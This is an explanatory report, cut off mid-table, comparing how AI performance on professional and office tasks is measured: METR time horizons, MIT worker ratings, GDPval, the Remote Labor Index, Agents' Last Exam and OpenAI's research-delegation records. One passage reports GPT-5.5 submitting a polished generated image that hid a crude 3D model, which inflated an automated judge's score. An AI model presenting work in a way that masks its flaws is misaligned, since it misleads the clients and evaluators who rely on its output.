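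Their finding matters more for forecasts about jobs. Many everyday office tasks take between 2 and 30 minutes, and in that range a task's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it, even in software. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate changes less with task length in text-based work generally, so estimates that sort such work by duration alone may badly misjudge which tasks AI can do.

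Another weakness is that METR treats its human times as exact. Some rest on a few attempts, and METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, including people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The figure of 27 hours is therefore less certain than the claim that horizons are doubling every few months.

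Errors in task length distort the doubling time if they differ between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, which would make the newest models' horizons too low and the doubling time too long. Kwa and colleagues found the opposite bias when they applied their method to a version of SWE-bench, where people who knew the code had estimated the task lengths. These estimates were too low for the easiest tasks, which made weak models look weaker than they were. The doubling time came out at around 70 days, against 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks.

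Ge, Bastani and Bastani questioned in February 2026 whether the growth is exponential. The usual alternative is an S-shaped curve, which at first looks exponential and later levels off. METR's reply to such doubts is that it has seen no slowdown, and that when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings. It also found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 better than straight-line or hyperbolic growth did. The evidence since February favours METR, because the longest reported horizon has risen from about 12 hours to 27 on harder tasks. But an S-curve levels off without warning, so a good fit to past data is little help in predicting how long the growth will last.

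Extrapolations depend heavily on the doubling time. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 167 hours in the late summer of 2027.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Showing that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of temperature, and AI capability has no such scale. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows the problem, because a tenfold increase in the horizon did not always mean the same amount of improvement. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that models now finish software tasks that take people 27 hours, which they could not do until recently. Employers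 can use that claim without knowing how much more capable the models have become.

Very long tasks pose a different problem, because they tend to be collections of shorter ones. Cotra observes that five people can't usefully split up the work of fixing one bug, but a month-long project has parts that different people can do at the same time. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, one agent might divide up a project of any size and hand the pieces to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because everyone on a project benefits from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. To the extent that it does work, length would no longer separate the software work AI can do from the work it can't, and messiness, background knowledge and the difficulty of checking the result would matter more.

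## Worker ratings of AI output on thousands of job tasks

Unlike METR's software tasks, most office work can't be checked automatically. Only someone who knows the job can judge whether a reply to an angry customer or a plan for a training day is good enough. Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech therefore asked people to rate AI's answers to tasks from their own occupations. The July 2026 version of their study uses 60,845 ratings. They concluded that AI is improving gradually, at about the same speed on long tasks as on short ones. Their evidence is strong across task lengths but much weaker across kinds of work.

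### From a job description to a rating

Mertens and colleagues began with 18,786 tasks from O*NET. They had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save a worker on each task, and they kept the 11,768 tasks with an estimated saving of more than 10%. This excluded tasks such as hands-on repairs, so the results don't measure the gap between AI's ability at written and physical work.

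GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of the remaining tasks, in about 150 words each. An example had to contain all the information needed, require only a written answer, and represent a meaningful part of the real task. For instance, writing a procedure for helping clients eat covers at most a tenth of what a home health aide does when helping them.

In one example, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand for a table of five. Starters are half price, food and alcohol are taxed differently, and the manager has given away a plate of nachos. One AI answer charged the guests who shared the calamari the full $12 between them instead of $6, and the person who rated it noted the factual errors. Another answer got every sum right.

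The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, giving each the same instructions and a 700-word limit. They recruited raters through Prolific, a paid-survey website, and required them to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each rater confirmed that an example was realistic, said how long it would take a person, and read answers from five models without being told that AI had written them.

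Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A score of 1 to 3 meant the answer needed substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant it met the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The main results count a score of 7 or more as a success.

The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems. The final set covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with five answers per example. The 60,845 ratings amount to about one per answer, so a single person's opinion usually decided whether an answer counted as a success. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but the data provide little information about any particular task.

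### How much of the work was usable

Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These averages include some old and very small models. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

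Success also varied between O*NET's job families, which are broad groups of occupations. It was lowest for legal work, at 49.8%, and highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. The gap is 0.81 in log-odds, or about two years of progress at the leading models' rate of improvement of 0.41 a year. Some of the gap may come from the raters, since standards may differ between occupations and lawyers may be stricter.

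The figure for repair work covers only the written side of these jobs, not physical tasks such as replacing a pump. The smaller job families also have few ratings. When Mertens and colleagues had collected about 17,000 ratings, only 120 were for installation and repair, and 40 were for farming, fishing and forestry.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

The study's main question was how AI's success changes with the length of a task. On a graph of success against the time a person needs, a steep curve means that AI does nearly all short tasks and fails at nearly all long ones. A better model then moves the boundary, and AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at the tasks just beyond the old one. People who do those tasks get little warning. Mertens and colleagues call this a "crashing wave." If the curve is flat, AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, and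 a better model raises success by a similar amount at every length. They call this a "rising tide." In an interview for MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (August 2026), Mertens compared it to standing on a beach: "we see the water rising around everyone, step by step."

For all 41 models together, the curve is:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

T is the number of minutes a person needs to do the task. The predicted success rate is 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task, and 55% for a 1,000-minute task, which is about two working days. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which lowers the success rate by six or seven percentage points over this range.

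When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. If a model succeeds on half the tasks of a given length, a slope of −1.08 means it succeeds on about 75% of tasks a tenth as long and 25% of tasks ten times as long. With a slope of −0.27, the figures are 57% and 43%.

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons implies an even steeper curve for a single model, with a slope of about −2.0 per tenfold increase in task length. The slope of −1.08 may be gentler because a curve fitted to many models of different strength is flatter than the curve for any one of them.

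According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best models in March 2025 succeeded almost every time on software tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on those that took more than about four hours. The MIT group's curve for leading models at that date gives success rates of 76% on four-minute office tasks and 65% on four-hour ones. AI was therefore less reliable on office tasks than on software tasks when the tasks were short, but far more successful when they were long.

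MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's pattern as a jump from almost never to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". At the MIT group's estimated pace, the same climb on office tasks would take about a decade.

### What a doubling time leaves out

METR sums up progress by how quickly the time horizon doubles, and Mertens and colleagues calculated the equivalent for office tasks. For the leading models, they added a term for R, the release date in years since January 2023:

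log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(T) + 0.411 × R

Doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds by 0.308 × log₁₀(2), or 0.093. Newer models raise them by 0.411 a year, or 0.034 a month. The length of task that AI completes at a fixed success rate therefore doubles in the time it takes for progress to make up the 0.093:

doubling time = |slope| × log₁₀(2) / monthly gain in log-odds = 0.093 / 0.034 = 2.7 months

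This doubling time is shorter than METR's latest figure for software, 3.6 months, but the yearly gain is smaller. With a slope of −2.0, METR's pace works out at a gain of about 2.0 in log-odds a year, nearly five times the gain on office tasks. The doubling time for office tasks is short because their curve is flat. When length hardly affects success, a slight improvement is enough to reach the same success rate on much longer tasks.

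The next table gives success rates now and a year later. It assumes that the 50% horizon doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold in a year, regardless of the slope.

| Slope | Tasks ten times shorter than today's horizon | Tasks at today's horizon | Tasks ten times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | 57% → 63% | 50% → 56% | 43% → 49% |
| −1.08 | 75% → 89% | 50% → 73% | 25% → 47% |
| −2.0 | 88% → 98% | 50% → 86% | 12% → 45% |

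The log-odds rise by 0.24 in the top row and by 0.98 in the middle row, about four times as much, although both rows have the same doubling time. A firm with tasks at today's horizon would gain six percentage points in the top row and 23 in the middle row. The gains in the top row are almost identical across the three task lengths, a pattern the MIT group calls a rising tide.

Because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, the estimated horizon varies widely with the success rate chosen. For the leading models of the third quarter of 2025, the equation gives a horizon of under three minutes at 80% success, two and a half hours at 70%, and about 1,400 hours at 50%. The last figure is more than eight months of work and far outside the data, since only a tenth of the examples took longer than about 25 hours. Small changes in the estimates also move the horizon a long way. Mertens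 and colleagues first put the 50% horizon for mid-2024 at roughly three hours, and the July equation gives about 30 hours, although the estimated success rate on a three-hour task rose only from 50% to 58%.

They recognise the problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Leading models' success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year, and their failure rates were halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. These figures are more suitable than the doubling time for comparing office work with software.

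### Newer models and larger models

AI can improve because developers build bigger models or because they find better ways to build models of the same size. Mertens and colleagues separated the two by comparing models with more and fewer than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by comparing models from 2025 with older ones. These are the success rates that their equations give for a very short and a very long task:

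| Comparison | Five-minute task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller → larger models | 65% → 74% | 50% → 55% |
| 2023–24 → 2025 models | 65% → 72% | 47% → 56% |

The larger models' lead was nearly twice as big on the short task as on the long one, while newer models improved on both by similar amounts. These patterns held when the researchers looked at size and age together. So size alone would have made AI's abilities more uneven across task lengths. Something else in the newer models, perhaps better training, seems to have helped more with long tasks.

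The group also tested whether leading models were improving faster on long tasks than on short ones. The estimated difference was 0.027 in log-odds per year for each tenfold increase in length, with a standard error of 0.031, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's rate of improvement therefore looks even across written tasks of different lengths.

### Could the flat curve come from the method?

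People are poor judges of how long work takes, and errors in the times would flatten any curve because some tasks recorded as long would really be short, and vice versa. To address this objection, Mertens and colleagues ran a simulation in which they assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the times, and fitted the curve again. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. METR (2026) found that 80% of its own researchers' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about a factor of two.

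However, the simulation overestimates how large the errors must be to produce the flat curve, because it added errors to workers' reported times as though those times were accurate. If the reports already contain errors, part of the spread in the data is noise, and smaller errors are enough. A rough calculation from the spread of reported times gives a necessary median error of a factor of about 2.4. Errors as large as METR's would turn a true slope of about −0.5 into −0.27. Noise in the times may therefore explain a good part of the difference from METR, though probably not all of it.

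Unreliable ratings could also make the slope look flatter. Suppose raters accepted 40% of the bad answers and rejected 20% of the good ones. A true slope of −0.65 would then look like −0.27, and AI's yearly gains would look smaller than they were. As a partial check, Mertens and colleagues compared raters who passed all four attention checks with raters who failed one. The slopes were almost the same (−0.267 and −0.272), but across all 41 models, log-odds rose by 0.41 a year in the attentive group's ratings and 0.34 in the other group's. Carelessness therefore doesn't seem to explain the flat curve, but it may hide some of the progress. The check can't detect attentive raters who miss a mistake because the answer reads well.

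The mix of tasks seems to explain little of why METR's curve is steeper. METR's list includes tasks of a few seconds that AI almost never fails, and the MIT list does not, but when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope only changed from −1.08 to −0.99. They also checked whether pooling 41 models had flattened the MIT curve, and found that the curves for individual models were not consistently steeper.

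They think the most important difference is probably the nature of the work. METR's tasks have a definite right answer, such as finding a bug, while many office tasks have many acceptable answers. There is some support for this within software. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) pointed out that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Price should roughly track the hours of work involved, and METR's researcher did not know why it did not predict success.

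Records of actual use also give longer horizons than METR's tests. Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which METR's tests put at a 50% horizon of about two hours. Success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours for requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface, mainly by businesses, and at about 19 hours on the Claude website. Claude judged its own success, so the figures are weak evidence about quality. Anthropic suggests that the horizons are longer than in METR's tests because users break long tasks into steps and correct mistakes as they go, and because they tend to bring tasks that they expect to work.

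### Long tasks with short answers

Mertens and colleagues propose a model of why some curves are steeper than others. Suppose a task contains N critical steps, each dependent on the ones before, and N grows with the task's length T:

N = N₀ × T^γ

N₀ is a constant, and γ sets how quickly the number of steps grows as tasks get longer. An AI succeeds if it completes at least N steps before making a fatal mistake. The number it completes varies from attempt to attempt, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale, so the slope of the curve is −γ/σ.

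Suppose σ is the same in software and office work, and the number of steps in software grows in proportion to time (γ = 1). An office slope a quarter as steep then means γ is 0.25 for office work, so a task ten times as long has only 1.8 times as many dependent steps. That is believable for some work, such as a long report whose sections hardly depend on one another. In a program, by contrast, one wrong line near the start can ruin everything after it.

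The survey's design may also have kept the number of steps down. One example task, which workers said would take a week, asks for a nine-month programme to train new leaders at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, with a budget, selection criteria and a plan for measuring results. In a real firm, much of that week would presumably go on talking to managers, checking costs and revising the plan. The AI was given all the facts it needed in a short paragraph and could write at most 700 words. The rater then judged a plan that nobody had tried to carry out. AI's success may well fall only slowly as tasks get longer when the product is a written plan. It may well fall much faster when the AI must also gather the information, use other software and deal with the consequences of its earlier choices, but the study didn't test that kind of work.

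### Smooth averages and sudden changes

The study's case against crashing waves depends on sorting tasks by length. A sudden gain on tasks grouped some other way, such as those that involve spreadsheets, would be spread across all the lengths and might look gradual. Suppose that each year, eight to ten out of every 100 office tasks went from never usable to always usable. The average share of usable output would rise by eight to ten percentage points a year, about what Mertens and colleagues found, but people who did those particular tasks would have seen a sudden improvement. METR's software tasks partly fit this pattern, since repeated attempts at the same task mostly all succeed or all fail. The MIT data can't show whether office tasks do too, because they contain at most two examples of each task, and only five models attempted each example.

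Length also mattered very little to whether an answer was usable. In the statistical model with length alone, the pseudo-R², a measure of how much better the model fits than a simple average, was 0.005. With the release date added, it was only 0.017 for the leading AI models. Other factors account for almost all of the difference between usable and unusable answers. The flat curve is therefore poor evidence that AI's ability is even across tasks, and mainly shows that the unevenness does not follow length.

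The main evidence on whether AI improves faster at some kinds of work than at others is a chart in the study's appendix. It compares older and newer models by job family, using only tasks that both had attempted. AI improved by a similar amount in most families, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may reflect differences in how the tasks are structured. The chart should show a sudden mastery of legal or managerial writing as a whole, but a jump on a few tasks could easily go unnoticed because each family covers many occupations and hundreds of tasks.

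Job families also differ in how much task length affects success. In roughly half of them, success fell reliably with length, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. In the rest, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier estimate for personal care and service work was much steeper, at −0.93, but it was based on only 485 ratings, and no reliable slope in the larger data set is close to it.

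The comparison by family misses most of the gaps researchers have found elsewhere, because every task in it is written, self-contained and at least somewhat suited to a language model. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, which METR attributes partly to the models' poor vision. Plenty of office work involves clicking through programs with no convenient text version. The MIT results suggest that AI is improving at an even rate across written work, but a clerk's job may also include tasks on which AI is years behind.

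### The projection to 2030

Mertens and colleagues extended the trend in their equation and estimated that by 2030 leading models will produce usable answers to 88–97% of the tasks in their data, depending on length. The range is 85–96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better ones. These forecasts cover short written answers to self-contained requests, so they don't estimate the share of work that firms will hand over to AI.

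For a task of 2.75 hours, the median in the data, the equation gives a success rate of 70% in the third quarter of 2025 and 93% at the start of 2030. The projected rate doesn't reach 99% until late 2034, so work that can't tolerate mistakes would need checking for years after most answers were good.

The group calls its projection an upper bound because it thinks developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as quickly as before, improvements in algorithms may be slowing, and hardware is approaching physical limits. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve near 100%, where the researchers have few observations, although another type of curve gave similar results.

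Progress could also speed up, as it has on METR's software tasks, which would make the projection too low. If the rate of improvement halved from late 2025 on, the projection for the median office task at the start of 2030 would be 85%, and if it doubled, 99%. The newest models in the study date from August 2025. Ratings of models released since then would show whether progress on office tasks has slowed, held steady or sped up. They could be compared with the equation's prediction that at the end of 2026, leading models should produce usable answers to about 81% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

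## Tests built from professional work in many occupations

The workers in the MIT study rated short written answers, but much professional work ends in a larger product, such as a budget spreadsheet, a set of floor plans or an edited video. Three research groups have built tests from this kind of work. In 2026, leading models scored 83% on GDPval, about 25% on Agents' Last Exam and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only the GDPval score would expect AI to take over far more work than someone who saw only the Remote Labor Index score.

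### What the tests contain

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that OpenAI designed to cover a broad range of office work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. The occupations were chosen because they have high total pay and at least 60% of their tasks are digital. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional made. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a client's quote as a spreadsheet, using a price list and looking up the relevant international standards.

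Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's, both unlabeled, and choose the better one or call a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, so OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March.

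*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed, collected mostly through the online marketplace Upwork. They include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated adverts and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects at the launch in October 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

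The broadest of the tests is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by the University of California, Berkeley. Its 1,490 test cases come from past projects that had taken more than 250 experts in 55 fields days or weeks to complete. The AI works on a virtual computer with the software that professionals use. Where possible, a program checks the result against the expert's own, so tasks must be specific, such as rebuilding a particular game with matching maps and characters rather than "design a game". The AI passes only if it earns full credit. On the public tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 did best in the June paper, passing 24.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code agent running Fable 5 passed 22.0%.

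| Test | Unit of work | Human time | Standard for success | Best score at the date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One deliverable | 7 hours on average | Experts prefer it to a professional's work, or call a tie | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance project | 29 hours on average | A client would accept it, and it matches the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Whole project in professional software | Often days or weeks | Full credit, mostly from automatic checks | 24.0% (June 2026) |

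These scores are all for models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so the best current models would probably do better.

### Uneven results within each test

In GDPval's original results, the strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. In software development, experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to a human developer's, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The models did less well in many occupations that depend on relationships built over time, or on working out what a client really wants.

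These differences between occupations are rough, because each occupation's score rests on only five tasks. If a model went from always losing to always winning on one of them, the occupation's score would rise by 20 percentage points.

Scores on Agents' Last Exam also vary widely by field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55–85%, including partial credit, in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, about 50–55% in business and law, and under 25% in education. The two models come from different companies, but their scores rank the fields similarly. Sun and colleagues suggest that both have intrinsic strengths and weaknesses, and that their training included far more tool use in areas close to coding than in specialised professions. The ranking also depends on the test. Legal work came last in the MIT ratings, but business and law together rank just below the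 two leading groups on Agents' Last Exam. The tasks that testers choose to represent a field may affect its score as much as the field itself.

Early AI successes on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* were concentrated in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and adverts, report writing and data retrieval. Project length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do the work. The Center for AI Safety found that success was flat or slightly higher on projects that took people longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or play-test a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

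On GDPval, by contrast, models did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The task lengths are themselves uncertain, since the professionals' estimates give a median of five hours for the 220 tasks, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) later gave a median of 2.34 hours for the same tasks. Because one test shows a decline with length and another doesn't, task length can't explain most of the unevenness in office work.

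### Why the scores are so far apart

Some of the gap between the tests comes from the grading. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval, but much of its losing work seems to have been usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts look at the deliverables that had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", about 48% judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and 23% preferred the AI's version after all. If 29% of the 61% of GPT-5's deliverables that lost were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit. If graders had only judged whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored about 82%.

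Strict pass marks give lower scores than partial credit. On the 67 easiest tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Codex with GPT-5.5 earned 64.7% of the available credit but passed only 38.1% of the tasks. Many tasks also score zero if the work fails a basic condition, such as that a file opens or that a cutting tool doesn't hit the part. The partial-credit score is more useful to a firm that can cheaply fix the remaining errors, and the pass rate is more useful to a firm that needs finished work.

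Using AI to grade the work can inflate scores even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows why an AI judge may be fooled. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which today's AI agents are weak at.

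The type of product also matters. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, with outputs such as documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, because evaluators need to see or hear the result in a web browser. Brand and Burnham attribute its low scores partly to its longer projects and partly to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. Scale AI's analysis of early failures supports this explanation. About 46% of the failed projects were poor quality, often childlike, and 36% were incomplete, for instance because a video stopped early or a file was missing. One missing file can lead a client to reject a project, even if the rest is good.

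Missing context lowers scores too. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, hides the relevant documents among files about unrelated clients and projects. Its tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours on average, yet the best score in February was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Mercor also revised its tasks to make them harder for AI, so the messy files may explain only some of the difference.

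The briefs in the Remote Labor Index contain everything the freelancer needed, so missing context doesn't explain the AI's low scores. In Agents' Last Exam, the AI more often lacks knowledge of the profession. Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for graphical software, but agents often wrote their own scripts instead. GPT-5.5 running in Codex passes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands, so it is far better at that kind of work than at the wider range of professional work.

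### Change across model generations

These tests give mixed evidence on whether the gaps are shrinking. In 2025 the best scores were 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a difference of 3.6 in log-odds. By February 2026 they were 74% and 4.2%, and the difference in log-odds had grown to 4.2, so AI had improved faster at the office deliverables, where it was already stronger. By July the best Remote Labor Index score had jumped to 15.8%. That would make the difference smaller than in 2025, unless the best GDPval score had risen from 83% in March to above 87%.

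Part of the July jump came from changes to how the agents were tested. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little specialist software. The Center for AI Safety now gives them up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent also criticises the work until it accepts it or the budget runs out. That budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Employers can use the same methods, so the improvement is real, but it overstates how much the models themselves improved.

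Agents' Last Exam allows a cleaner comparison, because Sun and colleagues ran three successive Claude models in the same software. They also divided the tasks into three groups. The Near-Term tasks are ones that today's agents can partly do, the Full-Spectrum group has at least one task from each of the 55 fields, and the Last-Exam group contains the hardest tasks. These are the pass rates:

| Model in Claude Code | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
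|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0% |

From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5, the pass rate rose 13 percentage points on the Near-Term tasks and 8 on the Full-Spectrum tasks. The gains were nearly equal in log-odds, at 0.68 and 0.60, even though the gap in pass rates widened.

The models made no visible progress on the hardest tasks. Even their average partial credit was lower for Fable 5, at 5.2%, than for Opus 4.7, at 10.0%. But Sun and colleagues put these 38 tasks in a separate group because most agents failed them completely, so zeros were likely. Other runs have solved a few. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 8.6% of the hardest tier and 26.2% overall. The hardest group mainly shows how far AI still had to go in mid-2026, and later models may start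 to pass its tasks quite suddenly.

A new model can be better than its predecessor at one kind of work and worse at another. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between two models' Elo scores predicts how often each will win a comparison. Astra scored about 90 points higher on multi-week projects with thousands of source files, which means it would win about 63% of comparisons with Sol. On the firm's version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 points lower and would win 44%.

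The loss may reflect effort more than ability. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, while Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. On the long projects, Astra was stronger than Sol at analysis but weaker at presentation. Here, at least, the newer model improved unevenly within office work, and an average of the two results would have shown a modest gain.

### What the averages leave out

The same average score can come from very different patterns of success. A model that scores 74% might succeed on each task about three-quarters of the time, so a worker would have to check everything. Or it might almost always succeed on three-quarters of the tasks and almost always fail on the rest. If a firm knew which tasks were which, it could then give the first set to the model and keep people for the second. Results on METR's software tasks mostly fit the second pattern.

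GDPval's 220 tasks also cover only part of each job. They match 208 O*NET tasks, or about five per occupation, while O*NET lists about 20 for the average occupation. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, with more source files per task, but this widens the range of jobs more than the coverage of any one job. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that requires talking to other people, extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. GDPval includes social workers, for example, but their tasks involve only documents and other files, not visits to families. The Remote Labor Index likewise excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that requires dealing directly with clients.

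The omitted tasks may well be the ones that AI does worst, since the original GDPval results were weaker in occupations that rely on relationships and judgment. If so, AI could score high in an occupation and still be unable to do an essential part of it. Even for the tasks that are included, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua and Na, 2026) found that graders in GDPval and two other tests had evaluated less than the full work product.

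All three tests leave out physical work, where AI is much further behind. Stanford HAI puts robots' success rate on real household tasks at 12%. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The results will show whether better language models also control robots better, but success may not carry over to real homes, because robots have done far better in simulations. Many office jobs also include physical work. An occupation could qualify for GDPval even if up to 40% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were non-digital.

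Someone also has to check the AI's work, which the scores don't count. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a professional would need with AI as:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Suppose a professional has the AI try a task first, reviews its output, and does the task without AI if the output isn't good enough. On average, a professional would take 404 minutes without AI, and reviewing the output took 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast. At GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate, with the other figures unchanged, the professional would be about 1.5 times as fast. Even if every deliverable were good enough, the professional would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because review would take up nearly all of the remaining time. Reviewers would probably get faster with practice,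 but better deliverables alone wouldn't remove this limit.

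## Uneven performance inside one occupation: AI research

GDPval and the other professional tests sample only a few tasks from each job. AI research can be studied more closely because AI companies keep records of the work their researchers delegate to AI agents. OpenAI published some of its records in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and more in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). METR has also tested models on parts of the job that no program can score. Agents succeed at some research tasks far more often than at others, but their success on delegated work has risen about as fast as their scores on software tests.

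### What researchers hand over

OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which is modelled on O*NET. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments and hardware, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January 2026, the largest category of agent output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

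People at OpenAI now give each other less technical help. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions on one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere instead.

The small share for planning is harder to interpret. OpenAI measured shares in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and deciding what to study next takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Researchers may also prefer to choose the direction themselves, even if an agent could do it well.

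### Success by length and by kind of task

OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed by using an AI classifier to judge each task's outcome, and it estimated how long the task would take a person. The September analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably overstates the agents' success rate, since tasks with a clear outcome are often easier to get right.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. The last column converts the gains to log-odds per year.

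| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
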